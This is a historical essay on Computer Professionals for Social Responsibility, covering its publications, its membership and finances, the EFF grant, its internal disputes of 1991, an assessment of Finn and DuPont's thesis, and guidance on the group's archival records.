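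CPSR led a successful lobbying effort to make SEMATECH consult a coalition of environmental groups and labour unions. SEMATECH did not need the coalition's agreement, but the requirement gave outsiders some access to a publicly subsidised project. One of Finn and DuPont's sharper criticisms is that CPSR's idea of responsible computing reflected the position of well-paid professionals and would have looked narrow to women in the chip plants. That seems a reasonable description of most of what CPSR published. The SEMATECH campaign is the main exception, although even there CPSR was acting on behalf of factory workers, few if any of whom were members.

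The Berkeley chapter produced *CPU*, an electronic journal for people who worked with computers. Its Peace and Justice Working Group wrote *A Computer and Information Technologies Platform*, which accepted that technology had made it easier to improve the quality of work but called its development "unruly, undemocratic and unconcerned with the basic needs of humanity". The platform was much more openly political than the national organisation's case against SDI. Both were chapter projects, so they show what some Berkeley members thought rather than CPSR policy.

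### The national information infrastructure

CPSR had supported the High Performance Computing Act of 1991, which paid for faster computers and networks and helped to produce Mosaic, an early web browser. The Clinton administration then proposed its national data network, the "national information infrastructure". CPSR thought the plan concentrated too narrowly on economic benefits. After a Newsletter piece in 1993 that called the network a "public interest opportunity", it set out its own proposals in "Serving the Community". (The report dates from 1994. Finn and DuPont, who are the source for its contents here, several times misdate it to 1984.)

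CPSR's main demand in the report was that the network serve the public interest as well as commerce. It believed that a network designed as it recommended could revitalise communities and the nation. It also wanted an "open market for content" and argued that the network could "level the playing field".

Finn and DuPont take the pairing of a left-wing demand with a right-wing one as a sign of confusion, but the two demands may support each other. The companies that own a network's cables can favour their own material or shut out small publishers, so an open market for content may depend on public rules about who can use the cables. The quoted passages leave open the harder question of who would pay to connect people and places that were not profitable to serve.

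Marc Rotenberg, who ran CPSR's Washington office, handed the report to Vice President Al Gore in person. CPSR had hired him for his skill as a lobbyist, and it could now put a document in front of people who were still deciding what to build. Finn and DuPont do not identify any change the administration made to its plans as a result.

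## How complete a record of the organisation are the publications?

The Newsletter is a good record of what CPSR did and how it was faring, including bad news. It is a much weaker record of what CPSR's leaders said to each other about the organisation's direction, which historians have had to look for in emails, private papers and interviews.

### Complaints, members and money

The editors printed criticism of CPSR from the beginning. Peter Hubbard's 1983 letter ran on page 2 under the heading "What is our real focus?" They also reported setbacks. Laura Gould's report on the refused conference booth gives only CPSR's side, but readers can check it against the press coverage. Finn and DuPont cite the report as evidence that activism harmed people professionally. That seems fair, although losing a booth was minor compared with the risk taken by defence workers in another Silicon Valley group,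 the Technology and Society Committee, who could have lost their security clearances.

The Newsletter also preserves a record of much of CPSR's routine business. It covered the annual meetings in Washington in 1989, at Stanford in 1990 and at MIT in 1991. A column of national news appears to be Finn and DuPont's source for saying that CPSR received a $5,000 grant to organise the first meeting of Privacy International, now a well-known British charity.

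The membership figures are especially useful and probably about right, since CPSR had no motive to make its decline look worse than it was. Finn and DuPont take the peak of 3,100 dues-paying members, in 21 chapters, from an item in the Summer 1991 issue. Membership had fallen to 2,100 by 1991 and to 1,800 by 1995, a loss of more than two-fifths in about six years. An outside source, Joe Giampapa's April 1989 notice to an academic mailing list, supports the peak figure by giving a membership of 3,000.

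CPSR's publicity was less careful. In a press release of July 1990, reproduced in Steve Jackson Games' *Formation documents and mission statement for the EFF* (1990), CPSR claimed "over 20,000 members". Someone probably typed an extra zero, since "over 2,000" would fit the decline well. According to Stanford Libraries, CPSR had local branches in at least 30 countries during the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with 1,800 members. Most of those branches must have been very small, or their members did not pay dues to the American organisation.

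CPSR was also fairly open about money. In the Fall 1989 issue Eric Roberts, then its secretary, described "the most serious fiscal crisis we have had since our founding". A year later, when Roberts was president, CPSR could not afford to replace its departing executive director, Gary Chapman, straight away. Finn and DuPont cite items in the Summer and Fall 1991 issues when they say that foundation grants had dried up and that CPSR might be unable to pay its staff.

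The publications give no annual budget, however, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. Stanford Libraries list a folder called "Budget 1987-1988", but it is among files on Mary Karen Dahl's study of the FBI database and may cover only that project.

### The Fall 1990 issue

On 10 July 1990 Mitch Kapor announced that the new Electronic Frontier Foundation would give CPSR $275,000 over two years for civil liberties work. It was the largest single donation CPSR had received. According to the press release, CPSR would hold round tables in Washington for lawmakers, the FBI, companies and hackers, write policy papers, and monitor how the government investigated computer crime. Roberts announced the grant to members in the Summer 1990 Newsletter. The next issue devoted most of its known pages to the EFF and its founders.

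Barlow's "Crime and Puzzlement" was about a crackdown on young hackers. Barlow later recalled that the Secret Service had seized more than 40 computers and 23,000 disks from teenagers in 14 American cities. Prosecutors had also charged Craig Neidorf, a college student, over an internal telephone company document he had published in his electronic magazine.

The EFF's mission statement came next, along with an overview of how the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments applied online. The EFF planned to educate the public and policymakers and to support lawsuits over free speech on computer networks. It also wanted to encourage new tools to give people without technical skills "full and easy access" to those networks. This last aim differed most from the Newsletter of the mid-1980s, whose best-known articles were about where computers should not be used.

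Very little of this material was written for CPSR. Barlow had written his essay at the request of *Whole Earth Review* and had put it online in June. The EFF had issued its mission statement at the July announcement. The issue therefore shows what the editors thought members should read, not what members believed. It also covered more of CPSR's usual topics than Finn and DuPont suggest when they write that nearly all mention of them had disappeared. A short item on page 31 reported that the Rockefeller Foundation was paying for the planning of Chapman's 21st Century Project, which was meant to direct technology policy towards "peaceful, productive, and environmentally sound goals".

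It is unclear whether the EFF's money bought the space. The press release does not mention the Newsletter, and members had already heard about the grant. The editors had also been running articles on civil liberties since 1986, when nobody was paying them to. Still, CPSR could not afford a new director, so it had good reason to accommodate its largest donor, whether or not anyone asked.

Finn and DuPont think the grant probably saved CPSR from financial collapse. This is open to doubt, because the issues they cite on the danger to staff pay came out a year after the grant. Those issues may describe an earlier low point, or CPSR may have had money for civil liberties but too little for anything else. The grant could have helped with general costs only indirectly, by paying for work that CPSR would otherwise have had to fund itself.

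### The argument of February 1991

CPSR's leaders held a retreat in February 1991 to discuss its future, and several of them emailed statements beforehand. Winograd and Ornstein expressed their doubts about the civil liberties work in these statements. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into one organisation for "civil liberties activities" and another that would be a "left-wing computer-professional community". Lucy Suchman was more guarded, saying she had long felt that people used "drift" and "development" as alternative names for the course CPSR had taken.

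At the end of the month Roberts emailed members about a symposium on CPSR's future, to be held on 23 March. He named crises in the organisation's programme, finances and "activist base", and wrote that they had gone on so long that "the word 'crisis' no longer seems appropriate".

The Newsletter covered the financial crisis and the loss of members, but the argument about the programme is much harder to find in print. The closest thing to it among Finn and DuPont's references is a report of the 1989 annual meeting, where Winograd, then president, asked what a changing world meant for CPSR and called for "new opportunities for using computers to benefit people everywhere". According to Finn and DuPont, the leaders were divided at the time between keeping to reliability and risk, taking up several subjects, and closing CPSR. The passages they quote from the speech contain no hint that closure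 was being considered.

The February statements probably never appeared in the Newsletter. Finn and DuPont quote all of them from Winograd's papers, and the articles they cite from the Winter–Spring 1991 double issue are about encryption, communications privacy, the SEMATECH campaign and Privacy International. This is far from proof, since they cite only a few items from any one issue, and the dispute could have come up in a letter or a president's column. The double issue and the one after it are the places to check.

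Roberts's email shows that the leaders were not hiding CPSR's troubles from members. CPSR had begun as a mailing list, and its people still did much of their arguing by email. The 1982 debate about moral and technical objections to military computing also survives mainly in messages that Winograd kept. Someone who reads only the Newsletter will therefore tend to see decisions without the disagreements behind them.

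### Finn and DuPont's thesis

Finn and DuPont used the Newsletter alongside Winograd's and Roberts's papers at Stanford, CPSR material at the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota, and papers that Alan Borning, another leading member, shared with them. They also interviewed Borning, Ornstein, Roberts, Suchman, Winograd, Brian Cantwell Smith and Doug Schuler.

They argue that CPSR moved from limiting computing to promoting it, and they try to use this thesis to link two well-known histories. Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* is about the Cold War habit of treating the world as a system that computers could model. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* is about the growth of a belief in Silicon Valley that networks would free people from bureaucracy.

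Finn and DuPont also describe the change in philosophical terms borrowed from Andrew Feenberg. They see early CPSR as "substantivist", holding that a technology carries values of its own and shapes society accordingly, and later CPSR as "instrumentalist", holding that people can design technology to serve good ends. They add that members originally saw responsibility as a matter of their own professional choices, and that the Washington office replaced this with lobbying.

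The Newsletter's lead articles support the thesis quite well. In the mid-1980s they included Winograd on Strategic Computing and David Parnas on why he would not work on SDI. In the early 1990s they included Barlow on the electronic frontier and CPSR's hopes for a national data network.

The dates fit less well, as the statement on the Internet worm has already shown. According to the July 1990 press release, CPSR also warned a House committee in 1989 that a rush to pass computer crime laws might "discourage the beneficial acts of the many". The grant therefore expanded a position that CPSR already held. The membership figures also make it harder to argue that the new subjects drove people away, because membership peaked two or three years after CPSR took up civil liberties. Membership later fell as the Cold War ended and the EFF arrived, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the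 effects of the two.

CPSR also continued to object to particular uses of computers. Its criticism of Lotus Marketplace appeared in the same issue as Barlow's essay. CPSR's files at Stanford include several folders on Caller ID, which shows a caller's number to the person being phoned. One folder is titled "FCC wipes out caller ID protections", which suggests that somebody at CPSR was worried about callers' privacy.

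The philosophical labels are the weakest part of the argument. CPSR's main case against SDI was that nobody could test the software well enough to trust it. Someone who thinks of technology purely as a tool can make that case, because it is about whether the tool would do its job. The same person could consistently oppose computers in missile defence and want them in every public library.

Finn and DuPont interviewed Smith, Ornstein, Suchman and Winograd, who were all involved in CPSR at or near its start. Ornstein, Suchman and Winograd also wrote some of the 1991 complaints that the thesis relies on, and commented on a draft. Finn and DuPont list no interview with Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Washington office, and Chapman had died in 2010. Their account of CPSR's change of direction therefore comes largely from people who had doubts about it. Finn and DuPont acknowledge that their version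 may seem unfamiliar even to those who lived through it.

In its notice of CPSR's closure, the Public Sphere Project said the organisation had grown into a "big tent". This description is kinder than Finn and DuPont's thesis and probably more accurate for the publications as a whole, since new subjects joined the old ones more often than they replaced them. The thesis best fits what the national organisation published about networks from 1990 onwards.

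### Where the papers are

Finn and DuPont do not list the largest collection among their sources. Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records* (2019) describes 96 boxes that CPSR donated in 2008, containing material from 1980 to 2004, including board minutes. Archivists have listed the folders but have not physically processed the collection. Many folder titles are only a word or two, such as "Message", "Errors" or "Dreams", and appear to be shortened headlines. "Calculated lies" occurs three times, so the boxes may contain many duplicates. The call number, M1633, distinguishes the collection from Stanford's other CPSR collection, which has almost the same name.

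That other collection, SC1199, is much smaller, at eight cartons, but it has minutes, project proposals and correspondence from 1980 to 2007. Part of it came from Roberts. Its contents list, the Online Archive of California's *Records Accession ARCH-2014-081*, has enough typing errors to make keyword searches unreliable; one folder, for example, is listed as "Si8licon Valley Toxics". The minutes in the two collections are the obvious place to look for what the board decided after the 1991 retreat. The retreat statements are in box 22 of Winograd's papers, a separate Stanford collection.

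The Charles Babbage Institute, at the University of Minnesota, has copies of the Newsletter, the working papers on the FBI database and the National Test Bed, and Parnas's essays on SDI. CPSR's old web pages also survive and are the main source for its electronic bulletins. The paper record is thinnest for CPSR's last years, because the organisation lasted until 2013 and neither of Stanford's two CPSR collections goes beyond 2007.

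Volume numbers in published citations are not a reliable guide for ordering an issue from these collections. In addition to the errors already mentioned, Finn and DuPont place a Spring 1991 news item in volume 10, although that year was volume 9. They also date Chapman's article on SEMATECH Winter–Spring 1991 but give the issue number as 4, which belongs to the fall. Sometimes the correct date can be worked out from the contents. Finn and DuPont list a $100,000 Rockefeller award to the 21st Century Project under Summer 1990, but the Newsletter was still reporting money for the planning phase that fall, so the award must belong to Summer 1991.

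An unexpected issue number may still be correct. Finn and DuPont cite Summer 1993 as number 2 of its volume, when summer issues were normally number 3. CPSR may have fallen an issue behind that year, which would explain the double issue of Winter 1994. The safest way to request an article is by its title, the season and year of the issue, and the page.
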